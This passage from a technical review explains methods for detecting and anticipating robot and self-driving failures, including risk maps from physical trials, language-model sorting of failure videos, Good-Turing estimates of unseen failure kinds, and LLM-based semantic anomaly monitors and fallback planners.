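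Next, the program combined the simulated failures and the real results into a risk map. It used Gaussian process regression, which estimates the value at an untested point mainly from results at nearby points. For each of the last ten trials, it picked a position that was marked safe on the map and far from earlier trials, then updated the map with the result.

In the second experiment, a small race car followed a winding path. The team varied the path's width and the car's speed, and used 30 physical trials. The table shows how often each map was right in 20 further physical tests per experiment.

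| Experiment | Actual outcome | Simulation only | With physical trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | Failure | 11% | 89% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | Success | 91% | 82% |
| Driving a small race car | Failure | 36% | 100% |
| Driving a small race car | Success | 100% | 100% |

The percentages for the block are consistent with nine failures and eleven successes. The physical trials raised the number of failures correctly predicted from one to eight and lowered the number of successes correctly predicted from ten to nine. That is a large gain for 20 trials, though the test was small.

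These failures did not appear in simulation because the physical arm could not reach every position the policy commanded. The car's tyres also slipped sideways at high speed, so the car began to fail at lower speeds than the simulator predicted. The program learned where both kinds of failure happened from the physical trials, without anyone describing the problems to it and without learning their causes.

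The method is better at finding missed failures than at correcting false predictions of failure, because all its physical trials tested positions that the simulator or the current map rated safe. If the simulator wrongly predicted a failure at some position, no trial would check it, and the robot might avoid a position it could have handled.

It also varied only two quantities in each experiment. The 900 simulated positions form a 30 by 30 grid, but a grid with 30 values for each of ten quantities would have about 590 trillion points. For larger problems, Parashar and colleagues suggest replacing the grid with a sampling method like Dawson and Fan's. *ROBOGATE* (2026) instead concentrates its simulated tests near the boundary between success and failure. It varies properties such as friction, mass and appearance, and aims to map the whole boundary instead of finding only the worst case. An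 engineer could use such a map to see, for example, how much friction a robot needs for a heavy object.

Physical trials can reveal a cause that nobody modelled, but only if it has an effect during the trials. The arm's limited reach showed up because its effect depended on the block's starting position, which the team was varying. A motor that overheats after three hours of work would probably not overheat in 20 short trials. Faults like that are more likely to appear in the operating records of robots already in use.

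## Building the list of failures from operating records

A robot at work can fail in ways that no simulator would produce, and its cameras and sensors often record what happened. Engineers can build a list of failure modes by sorting these recordings instead of writing the list beforehand, but nobody has time to watch thousands of them. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) uses language models to do this work.

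### From recordings to named groups

The method starts with video recordings of failures and the time each failure happened. A program works backwards and forwards from that time, using CLIP to represent each frame as numbers and keeping a frame only if it differs enough from the last one it kept. Ten seconds of a robot standing still might leave one frame, while a grasp, a slip and a fall would leave several.

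Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, then describes what happens in these frames and suggests a cause. For kitchen tasks, it also receives the robot's instructions and action plan, which help it tell a bad plan from a good plan carried out badly.

Another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, sorts the written explanations into groups and gives each group a name, a description and keywords. Because it sorts explanations instead of images, a dropped pot and a dropped egg can end up in the same group even though they look different. The number of groups isn't fixed in advance. The groups depend on the wording of the prompt, so the program repeats the sorting with several wordings and has the model merge the results into one list.

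Finally, o4-mini assigns each recording to the groups that fit it best. If none fits, the program marks the recording as an outlier, which may lead to a new group later. In VLA-TuG's fixed list, such a failure could only go under "other".

Gupta and colleagues tried the method on three collections.

| Collection | Recordings | Some of the groups found |
|---|---|---|
| RoboFail | 100 simulated kitchen failures and 30 by a physical robot arm | Failed grasps and drops, wrong tool or container, misidentified objects |
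| Nexar | 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses | Rear-end collisions, failures to give way at intersections, unsafe lane changes, poor visibility |
| Indoor navigation | Collisions of a wheeled robot in simulated offices | Thin protruding objects, featureless walls, misjudged narrow gaps |

The dashcam videos show cars with human drivers, because no company had published a comparable collection of self-driving failures. The groups found in the videos resemble a list of pre-crash situations from the US Department of Transportation, and some of the indoor groups match ones that researchers had identified by hand. The method can therefore rediscover known kinds of failure. But both language models may have learned about such categories from their training text, so the match doesn't prove that the categories came from the videos alone.

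### How well the groups match the experts' list

RoboFail allows a closer check because experts had explained each failure and defined eight failure modes. Gemini's explanation agreed with the experts' in 76% of the simulated failures but only 57% of the physical ones. Agreement was lower, at 66–69% and 42–43%, when frames were chosen at a fixed rate, so the frame selection helped. Still, about two in five explanations of physical failures were wrong by this measure, and these errors carry over into the groups. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the models can produce plausible but incorrect explanations.

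o4-mini scored how similar each group was to each of the experts' eight failure modes. The merged list covered all eight modes, while a single round of sorting covered 90% on average. On a combined score, which also penalises groups that match no expert mode well, the merged list scored 96% and a single round scored 85%. An older text-sorting program, with a language model to name its groups, scored 87.5%. Since a single round scored lower than that program, the merged list's advantage over it came from merging several lists.

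The scoring was generous. The older program's four groups had names as vague as "Robot task failures" and "Flawed robot plans", yet o4-mini rated them as covering 87.5% of the eight modes. The same model also created the groups it was scoring, so the 96% does not directly measure agreement with people.

### Using the list to watch a robot

Gupta and colleagues then added the list to the prompt of a model that monitored for upcoming failures. The table gives F1 scores in percent. The unfamiliar data came from a different collection of crash videos and a different building.

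| Monitor | Driving, familiar | Driving, unfamiliar | Offices, familiar | Offices, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on labelled failures | 65.3 | 25.2 | 78.8 | 22.4 |
| Language model looking for anomalies | 12.3 | 49.7 | 40.0 | 27.2 |
| Monitor without the list | 54.1 | 69.6 | 67.4 | 40.5 |
| Monitor with the list | 71.4 | 77.9 | 77.2 | 50.0 |

The two bottom rows show the effect of the list alone, which raised the score by 8 to 17 points. The trained classifiers did well in familiar offices and poorly elsewhere, while the list remained useful in a new building. In one demonstration, the robot's policy treated a glass door as open space. The monitor detected a similarity to a known group of failures and switched to a backup planner, which avoided the door.

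F1 can make a weak monitor look good when failures are common. If half of the driving videos contained a crash, a monitor that flagged every video would have an F1 score of 67%. The warnings also came late, an average of 0.61 seconds before the crash with the list and 0.47 seconds without it. A car at 30 mph covers about 8 metres in 0.61 seconds, but needs about 13 metres to stop even if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared from the moment of the warning.

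The list may be more valuable for deciding what to teach the robot next. After the team collected 40,000 extra training samples in places that resembled the indoor groups, such as corridors with featureless walls, the robot's failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. The same number of samples from all over the building lowered it only to 34%. This was one robot in simulation, but it shows that engineers can use a list with imperfect explanations to find the right places to collect training data.

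### Unlabelled failures, but a known number of kinds

Many machines wear out with no visible change, so video would not help to sort their failures. In *Prognostics for Autonomous Deep-Space Habitat Health Management under Multiple Unknown Failure Modes*, Peters, Mohanty and colleagues (2024) instead sort sensor records that run until a system breaks down, to predict how long a similar system has left. In a habitat far from Earth, the crew may be absent and experts too distant to label each breakdown in time. Even on the International Space Station, the records list the cause of many electrical faults as "unknown".

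The method assumes that each failure mode has its own relationship between sensor readings and time to failure. At first, nobody knows which system failed in which mode. The program starts with a rough grouping and then alternates between two calculations. In one, it estimates how likely each mode is to have caused each breakdown:

share(k) = π(k) × fit(k) / [π(1) × fit(1) + … + π(K) × fit(K)]

Here K is the number of modes, π(k) is the estimated frequency of mode k, and fit(k) measures how well that mode's formula explains the system's actual lifetime. The other calculation uses these shares as weights to improve each mode's formula. It also reduces the influence of sensors that don't help predict failures of that mode, potentially to zero.

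Suppose two modes are equally common, and the breakdown fits them with values of 0.3 and 0.1. The program assigns 75% of the breakdown to the first mode and 25% to the second. As with softmax, the shares would be the same if the fits were much worse, at 0.0003 and 0.0001, so the program would divide a third kind of failure between the two existing modes.

Peters and colleagues tested the method on simulated systems with two failure modes and 20 sensors. With noisy sensors, it correctly identified 55% of failures from one mode and 91% from the other, because it put too many failures in one group. With less noise, it correctly identified 83–89% of failures from each mode.

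It also predicted the remaining life of simulated jet engines from a NASA dataset, in which either the fan or the compressor wore out. For engines with a long time left, it beat two methods that had received some or all of the failure labels, but it did worse than both for engines with at most 40 operating cycles left.

In both tests, the program was given the number of failure modes, which was two. It also assumed that each system fails in only one way, and that assumption rules out a system whose pump wears out because a filter has clogged. Peters and colleagues leave an unknown number of modes to future work. Gupta and colleagues' language model can set the number itself, but the result depends on how broadly it defines each group.

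### Adding labels while the robot works

The two methods above sort failures after they have happened. *ILeSiA* (Vanc, Franzese and colleagues, 2024) presents a system from TU Delft and the Czech Technical University that can stop the robot when it sees something unfamiliar and ask a person about it. The answer then becomes part of the training data.

A person guides the robot's arm through a task, such as opening a small door, while a camera near the gripper records it. When the robot repeats the movement, a network compresses each camera image to 12 numbers. The detector also uses the time since the movement started, because an open door is a problem at the start of the door-opening task but the desired result at the end.

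A Gaussian process then computes two values. The first, μ, estimates the risk from labelled images nearby, with 0 for safe and 1 for risky. The second, σ, measures the uncertainty of that estimate and grows as the new image becomes less like the labelled ones. The system adds them and limits the result to values between 0 and 1:

risk = μ + σ

It stops the robot if the risk exceeds 0.5. For a familiar, safe image, μ might be 0.05 and σ 0.10, for a risk of 0.15. If the image shows a missing peg, already labelled as a fault, μ might be 0.85 and σ 0.10, for a risk of 0.95. If it shows a human hand, which has never appeared before, μ might still be 0.05, but a σ of 0.75 would raise the risk to 0.80. Uncertainty thus works like the novelty scores of FAIL-Detect and FIPER, but is combined with the risk learned from labels into a single number.

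The supervisor then marks the scene as safe or risky, and the detector retrains in well under a minute. A harmless new object should interrupt the work only until someone labels it, whereas a detector with a fixed definition of normal would keep raising the alarm. The supervisor can also stop the robot when the detector misses something.

Vanc and colleagues tested the system on picking up a peg, opening a door and placing a peg. They trained it on 18 runs, some with labelled faults such as a turned peg or a cable caught in the gripper. The new faults, kept out of training, were human hands and clutter in the camera's view. The table compares the percentage accuracy of the Gaussian process with that of an ordinary small neural network that gives no separate estimate of uncertainty.

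| Task | Known faults, Gaussian process | Known faults, ordinary network | New faults, Gaussian process | New faults, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up the peg | 91.8 | 90.5 | 84.2 | 39.5 |
| Opening the door | 99.3 | 91.5 | 92.3 | 28.2 |
| Placing the peg | 94.6 | 93.9 | 73.9 | 52.1 |

The Gaussian process and the ordinary network performed similarly on known faults, but the Gaussian process recognised 85 of the 100 new ones and the network only 38. Labels also helped to detect faults that novelty did not reveal. With one training video of the peg task, the detector flagged hands but missed faults that looked much like normal operation. With four videos, it flagged nearly every fault in 35 test runs and was right 92% of the time overall.

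All 100 new cases were faults, so the test doesn't show how often a harmless new object would stop the robot. Hands and tangled cables are also easy to spot. Twelve numbers are too few to represent small differences in the peg's rotation, but with more than 16, the detector became uncertain even about familiar images. The robot also followed fixed paths in a laboratory with steady lighting. A policy that moves differently each time would produce many more unfamiliar images and questions for the supervisor.

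### Estimating what the list still lacks

However a team builds its list, it can use the same records to estimate how incomplete the list is. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the necessary formula while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953:

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / failures recorded

If a team has recorded 200 failures and 18 kinds appear exactly once, the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is 18 / 200, or 9%. If the team removed one failure at random, it would be new to the rest of the record only if it was the sole example of its kind. This is true of 18 of the 200 failures, so it would happen 9% of the time.

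The same result follows from probabilities. Let p(i) be the chance that a failure is of kind i, and let N be the number of failures recorded. The expected chance that the next failure is new is the sum, over all kinds, of:

p(i) × (1 − p(i))^N

The expected number of kinds seen once, divided by N, is the sum of:

p(i) × (1 − p(i))^(N − 1)

The two differ only by a factor of 1 − p(i), which is close to 1 for rare kinds. Nobody has to know the probabilities or the total number of kinds.

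The 9% is a share of failures, not attempts. If the robot fails in 5% of its attempts, about 0.45% of attempts, or one in 222, would end in a new kind of failure. The estimate is uncertain because chance affects how many kinds of failure appear exactly once. A second record of 200 failures from the same robot could easily contain 12 or 24 such kinds, which would give 6% or 12%.

The formula also doesn't give the number of missing kinds or the harm they could do. Thirty kinds that each account for 0.3% of failures add up to 9%, and so do 9,000 kinds that each account for 0.001%. The estimate also depends on how finely the team sorts failures. If the team merged "dropped a cup" and "dropped a plate" into "dropped an object", two kinds seen once would become one kind seen twice, and the estimate would fall. With a fixed list like VLA-TuG's, it could fall to zero just because every failure had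 to get one of ten names.

The calculation assumes that failures occur independently and that their probabilities stay the same. If 50 of the 200 failures came from one batch of faulty grippers, the record would contain less information than its size suggests. A software update can break the second assumption by removing some failures, introducing others and changing how often the rest occur. So can a move to a new site, where the robot may meet glass doors or wet floors that the old site did not have. In either case, the 9% applies only to the old conditions. Koopman (2025) makes a similar point in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that any software update or change of surroundings may invalidate past mileage as evidence of safety.

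Successful repairs also change the share of failures that are of new kinds. Suppose nine of every 100 failures are of new kinds, and engineers eliminate half of the other 91. About 45.5 known failures and nine new ones remain. New kinds now make up about 17% of failures instead of 9%, although they are no more frequent than before.

### Why repairs may leave most of the risk

The safety a team gains by repairing known failures depends on how the remaining risk is spread. Koopman (2018) illustrates this with two imaginary fleets of self-driving cars. Each fleet meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and drives a billion miles in testing. The last row of the table applies Good and Turing's formula to his example.

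| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in testing | Practically all, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Average distance between surprises after repairs | Much longer, perhaps with none left | 1.01 million miles |
| Estimated chance that the next surprise is new, before repairs | Close to 0% | About 99% |

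In the second fleet, engineers would repair nearly a thousand problems and gain almost nothing, because each problem would rarely have recurred. The two fleets have the same safety record before the repairs. A company can tell which kind of fleet it has by counting the surprises that occurred only once, provided that it didn't change the software during the billion miles.

The example assumes that each repair removes exactly one kind of surprise. Many repairs remove more than one, such as Uber's change to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. If the 100,000 kinds came in groups of 20 and each repair fixed a whole group, testing would reveal about 18% of the groups, and the distance between surprises would rise to about 1.22 million miles. If they came in groups of 1,000, the second fleet would do as well as the first. Sorting failures by cause is therefore useful only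 if engineers can repair the cause and not just the recorded instance.

Nobody knows how closely real roads resemble the second fleet. Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that there are too many rare situations to collect them all, partly because ordinary things can combine in unfamiliar ways. For example, if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, a car should stop, let the pedestrian cross, and then drive on. But if a construction worker is holding the sign, the car has to wait until the worker turns it. A car trained on signs, poles and people may not have learned to tell these two situations apart.

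He also doubts that adding training examples always fixes a known problem. He cites a March 2026 *Wired* report about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help Waymo train its robotaxis to stop for school buses. If such fixes fail, even a complete list of failures would not be enough.

Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) criticise "fly-fix-fly", the habit of driving until something goes wrong, fixing it and driving on. Koopman concludes in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that cars must also be able to detect when they have met something unexpected. Robotaxi companies now have people who can advise a car remotely, but the car first has to recognise that it needs help. Koopman and Widen write in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that industry safety standards also concentrate on reducing the risk from hazards that someone has specifically identified.

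### The first failure has to happen and be noticed

A list built from operating records can include only failures that have already happened. That may be acceptable when a robot drops a cup, especially if one robot's mistake can improve a whole fleet, but not when the first example is a pedestrian trapped under a car. Including near misses, as Gupta and colleagues' dashcam collection did, can help, but some failures happen without a near miss first.

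A person or program also has to recognise the event as a failure. Collisions are easy to recognise, but a robot that scratches a bowl while putting it on the right shelf may leave only a record of success, so a method that sorts failures would never receive the recording. The record can also be misleading. A program that sorted the Cruise fleet's fault reports would probably have grouped the dragging of the pedestrian with broken wheel-speed sensors.

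ILeSiA treats every image from a run as safe if the run ends without an alarm. If both the detector and the supervisor miss a failure, the images of it therefore become examples of normal operation, and the detector is less likely to stop the robot the next time that failure happens.

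## Asking language models what could go wrong

People can often recognise a danger that isn't in any operating record because they know in general how things burn, spill and mislead. Several research groups have tried to get the same general knowledge from language models, which learn from vast amounts of text. Sentinel's model checks whether a robot is making progress, whereas most of the systems below check whether something in the scene could cause trouble later.

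### Traffic lights on a truck

Tesla's driver-assistance software has reacted to switched-off traffic lights that a truck was carrying, and to pictures of stop signs on billboards. It recognised the objects correctly but not their context. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, call such a scene a *semantic anomaly*, meaning a combination of familiar things that misleads the robot. A detector that looks for unfamiliar images can easily miss it because each part of the scene is ordinary.

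Their monitor checks the scene twice a second. An object detector called OWL-ViT turns the camera image into short phrases, such as "a car on the road". A program then puts these phrases into a prompt for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that is now long out of date. The prompt has the model answer four questions about each object and then classify the scene as normal or anomalous. For a traffic light on a truck, the answers might run like this:

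- Is it common? Traffic lights are, but not on trucks.
- Can it influence the car? Yes, because the car obeys traffic lights.
- Can the car drive safely near it? Not if it treats the light as a working one.
- Could it cause an unsafe manoeuvre? Yes, the car might stop on a motorway.

In a simulated version of this scene, the model correctly identified the light as cargo.

The method needs no recorded failures, but people still supplied a good deal in advance. The prompt includes a worked example in which a car might mistake a pedestrian's green balloon for a green light, which is close to the problem with the truck. Elhafsi and colleagues noticed that the model's reasoning often followed such examples closely. They also wrote OWL-ViT's vocabulary by pairing objects with positions such as "near the road". If no phrase had placed a traffic light on a truck, the language model would have received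 a description of an ordinary traffic light.

### Invented billboards and missed signs

The team tested the monitor in CARLA, a driving simulator, on 50 anomalies and 1,585 normal observations. Some anomalies, such as an elephant in the next lane, were stranger than the Tesla cases. The table gives the results in percent. SCOD measures how uncertain the car's object detector is, and Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the image looks.

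| Monitor | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, descriptions from OWL-ViT | 92 | 22 |
| Language model, perfect descriptions | 100 | 8 |
| SCOD | 30 | 7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48 | 21 |

The scoring made high detection rates easier to achieve. One alarm while an anomaly was in view counted as a hit, but the team counted false alarms separately for each observation. A monitor that flagged 22% of observations at random would catch 92% of anomalies that stayed in view for ten observations. Mahalanobis distance was scored the same way and caught only 48% with nearly the same false-alarm rate, so the scoring alone does not explain the language model's result.

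Perfect descriptions removed all the misses and most of the false alarms. OWL-ViT had sometimes added billboards that did not exist, which made a real stop sign seem like a picture of one. But even with perfect descriptions, 8% of normal observations still raised false alarms, or about one every six seconds at two checks a second.

The language model also made mistakes. It flagged a building beside the road because the building could block the car's view, and it accepted a stop sign on a billboard as normal because cars should obey stop signs. When the team reordered the objects in these two descriptions, both answers flipped.

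A second experiment shows that spotting a misleading scene does not necessarily predict failure. A simulated robot arm had to put coloured blocks into bowls while another object lay on the table, sometimes one that resembled a block or bowl. The model flagged 86% of these lookalikes. When a lookalike was present, it flagged 83% of failed attempts and 90% of successful ones, so its alarms did not predict failure. Elhafsi and colleagues note that many of the failures had no clear cause, and that the arm failed about 30% of the time even with nothing extra on the table. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which builds on their approach, likewise argues that a model must be told the strengths and limits of the particular machine.

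### A fast check and a slow answer

A car or drone can't wait while a large model reasons about every image. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a fast check to flag scenes that differ from the robot's past experience. A slower model then assesses whether the difference matters, but only for the flagged scenes.

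The fast check uses a small language model to turn each scene description into an embedding (a list of numbers, as in RoboMD). It compares the new embedding, a, with each stored embedding, b, from normal operation:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose the stored embedding is (4, 3). A new scene at (3, 4) has a similarity of 24 / 25, or 0.96, while one at (0, 5) scores 15 / 25, or 0.60. The simplest version uses only the most similar stored scene, while the main tests used the top five. The team set the threshold so that about 95% of the normal scenes passed.

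On the CARLA scenes from the earlier study, with perfect descriptions, the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral caught 95% of anomalies with a 5% false-alarm rate, and the much smaller MPNet caught 69% at the same rate. The team also tried embeddings computed directly from the images, which would avoid errors in the descriptions. These embeddings caught 86% of anomalies with 5% false alarms. When the stored images came only from other routes, though, false alarms rose to 57% because the detector was again flagging harmless changes of scenery.

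The next table gives average times on a small computer suited to a drone, except for the two GPT models, which ran in the cloud.

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Finding objects in the image | 0.025 |
| Fast check with MPNet | 0.028 |
| Fast check with Mistral | 0.32 |
| Updating the flight plan | 0.023 |
| Slow answer from GPT-3.5 | 3.1 |
| Slow answer from GPT-4 | 18.9 |

A drone flying at 2.5 metres per second would cover about 8 metres before GPT-3.5 answered, and 47 metres before GPT-4 did.

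### Keeping the fallbacks within reach

The planner accounts for this wait. An engineer first chooses a maximum waiting time and places where the drone could go in an emergency, such as a field and a parking lot. The planner keeps computing a path to each of these places. After an alarm, the paths must share the same movements until the waiting time is over, so the drone can start moving before it has an answer without giving up any of the options. In practice, it usually slows down. If the answer is that the anomaly is harmless, the drone resumes its original task.

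In all 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the fallback that the language model had chosen. A planner that kept fallback paths but ignored the time the language model took to answer succeeded in 23% of the scenarios, and one that started planning only after receiving the answer succeeded in 15%. On a physical drone, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered the fast check, and GPT-3.5 correctly let the landing continue. When another drone occupied the landing spot, the system diverted to a free spot.

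Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone will reach the chosen fallback in time if the answer arrives within the limit, the model of the drone's motion is accurate and at least one fallback was reachable at the start. The simulations assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds, about half the average time GPT-3.5 later took, so the team had to use separate measurements to choose the limit for the physical drone. They leave for future work what the drone should do if an answer comes too late.

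The 100% also doesn't measure whether the model chose well. On written descriptions of unusual scenes for an air taxi, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous scenes and 10% of the harmless ones. GPT-3.5, which was fast enough for the drone, called for one in 82% of the dangerous scenes and 28% of the harmless ones. The system responds to a danger only if both checks catch it. If the fast check caught 95% of dangers and the slow one caught 89% of those, and their errors were independent, the system would respond to about 85%.

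Delay is still a problem for newer systems. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that time spent on diagnosis may cause the collision that the diagnosis was meant to prevent. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a monitor for autonomous ships that runs one check every one or two seconds, including the time the cloud model takes. In a small test with artificially edited images, it caught every hazard with about 4% false alarms. A two-second delay is often acceptable on a ship, but a car at 30 mph travels 27 metres in that time. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes running a compressed vision-language model on the car, alongside the main driving software. Because that model works directly from the image, it also avoids the errors that arise when one program describes a scene and another interprets the description.

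### Listing the dangers in advance

The most developed successor to the two-speed design is FORTRESS, presented in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025). It does the slow reasoning before an emergency and replaces the fallback places chosen by hand. During normal operation, a vision-language model marks possible refuges in the camera image, such as empty flat roofs for a drone. Another model lists broad dangers that the surroundings might contain, such as "near human" or "high temperature".

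FORTRESS then uses embeddings to compare descriptions of nearby places with each danger on the list. It sets a separate threshold for each danger from descriptions of safe scenes, and treats a place as unsafe if its description is closer to that danger than the threshold allows. The comparison is fast enough for the planner to route around unsafe places as soon as an alarm sounds. In one example, the system accepts an empty ladder but avoids one with a person on it, even though a person alone isn't alarming.

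The table gives balanced accuracy in percent for two sets of invented descriptions and for data that ANYmal, a four-legged robot, collected in a room under construction. The first three rows use FORTRESS with ten dangers and different embedding models. In the last three, a language model classified each description on the spot.

| Method | Boat | Vehicle | ANYmal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS, Voyage AI | 97 | 89 | 73 |
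| FORTRESS, Qwen2 | 72 | 78 | 90 |
| FORTRESS, OpenAI | 81 | 90 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 76 | 61 | 64 |
| o3-mini | 83 | 83 | 87 |
| o4-mini | 76 | 86 | 85 |

Ganai and colleagues report that FORTRESS was more accurate than asking a language model at runtime. That is true only if FORTRESS uses the best embedding model for each dataset, and the best one was different each time. With Voyage AI's embedding model, the best on average, FORTRESS was much less accurate than o3-mini on the only data from a physical robot. An engineer would need labelled examples of danger to know which embedding model to pick.

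FORTRESS also goes back to using a list, with ten kinds of danger on it. Ganai and colleagues argue that dangerous scenes vary endlessly in detail but mostly belong to a few broad kinds. "High temperature" covers far more than "burning roof", and a model can write a new list for each site. But a danger very different from all ten entries would still look safe.

### When the request is the problem

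A robot can also do exactly what it was told and still fail the person who asked. It might enter a room with a "Do Not Disturb" sign on the door, or throw water on a fire next to live wiring. *WSM-Aware HRI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats these cases as *world-state mismatches*, in which an instruction assumes something the robot cannot confirm. It distinguishes five types: faulty task logic, physically unsuitable objects, steps in the wrong order, breaches of social or ethical norms, and conflicts between users.

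The system checks an instruction before the robot does anything irreversible. Suppose a person asks for a drink of water and the only cup is opaque. GPT-4 Turbo lists the request's assumptions, including that the cup contains enough water, and the evidence needed to check them. The robot might weigh the cup or query a smart coaster. A second call to the model revises the assessment using the result. If the cup is nearly empty, the robot can offer to refill it instead of handing it over.

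Zhang and colleagues tested ten scenes five times each, with small variations, and compared the results with labels that three annotators had agreed on. The full system identified the right type of mismatch in 88% of the 50 trials, compared with 46% for the language model alone and 74% for the system without data from connected devices or other digital records. The two scenes with conflicting users, a family arguing over a television and a patient who wants to stop a treatment, were the hardest, with three correct trials out of five each.

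In a separate test using only written prompts, the model identified 58 of 60 mismatches when given the digital evidence and ten of 60 without it. The team designed the test so that the evidence would be decisive, since general knowledge can't establish whether a particular light is already off. They also supplied the device readings as text, so the experiments don't show how the system would perform with a faulty sensor or an outdated calendar.

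Ten scenes are enough to show that the idea can work, but not how well it would work in a home or hospital. Each scene was built around a possible mismatch, so the trials also provide little evidence about needless interruptions. Such interruptions could be frequent because the definition counts an assumption as a mismatch whenever the robot can't verify it, even if it is true.

### Dangers that never come up

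None of these systems guarantees that the model's answers will include the relevant danger. The thresholds in FORTRESS, like others set without examples of failures, limit only false alarms. Asking repeatedly helps only with dangers that sometimes appear in the answers. If a danger appears in 80% of answers, three independent attempts would produce it at least once about 99% of the time.

The published hit rates may also overstate how well the models spot dangers. The traffic lights on the truck were already a news story, so text-davinci-003's training data could have included them. Sinha and colleagues built their written scenes from their own lists of objects and hazards. Such tests measure how well a model recognises dangers that researchers had in mind, and it is hard to see how anyone could test for dangers they hadn't thought of.

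Some dangers are missing from the scene description the model receives. In the Tempe crash, a description based on the software's labels would never have mentioned a pedestrian. Scene descriptions also don't reveal faults in the robot itself. When Elhafsi and colleagues tested their monitor on mistakes by the car's object detector, it caught 9% of them with 42% false alarms. SCOD caught 80% with 46% false alarms, so the two kinds of monitor are better used together.

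### Carrying hot water away from people

Even if no one can list every cause of failure, a robot can work in a way that makes a failure less damaging. *Failing Gracefully*, an undated proposal from George Mason University, gives the example of a robot carrying a bottle of hot water past a person in a hallway. The robot holds the bottle on the side away from the person in case the bottle falls. This precaution works whether the cause is a power cut, a worn gripper or a software crash, so no one has to predict which it will be.

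The planner chooses the path with the lowest total cost, adding up the following at each step:

cost = movement cost + w × sum of (chance of harm × severity)

The sum covers everything nearby that the robot or its load could damage. The chance of harm is calculated as if a failure has already happened, so the planner doesn't need an estimate of how likely failures are. The weight w sets how much extra movement the planner will accept for safety.

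Suppose w is 1 and the direct path has a movement cost of 1.0 and a 40% chance that a dropped bottle would hit the person. A detour raises the movement cost to 1.5 and lowers the chance to 5%. If hot water has a severity of 10, the total cost is 1.0 + 4.0 = 5.0 for the direct path and 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. If cold water has a severity of 1, the totals are 1.4 and 1.55, so the robot takes the direct path.

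The program estimates the chance of harm from how much the carried object, viewed from above, overlaps with whatever is below it. If half of a cup is over a phone, the chance is at least 50%. The calculation ignores rolling, bouncing and splashing.

The only test used four paths for a simulated arm carrying an object across a table. The team ran each path 60 times with a 25% chance of a drop on each run, which gives about 15 drops per path.

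| Path | Movement cost | Predicted harm | Total cost | Harm in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.60 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

The formula correctly identified the safest and the most harmful path, but it badly underestimated the differences between paths. Path 2 did 14 times as much harm as path 3, but the planner would have chosen it because it had the lowest total cost. With w at 1.2 instead of 1, the planner would have chosen path 3. Some of the difference in harm may be chance because there were so few drops, but the result shows that the choice of path can depend on w, a weight somebody has to choose.

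The planner also needs estimates of what could get hurt and how badly. In the test, the team set the severities by hand, at 10 for red objects and 2 for white ones. *Failing Gracefully* acknowledges that a robot in a real home would rarely have such information, and suggests that vision-language models could estimate how fragile or valuable things are. That would bring back the problem of dangers nobody mentions. If the model gave a high severity to scalding a person but none to soaking a power strip, the robot would steer the water around the person and over the power strip.
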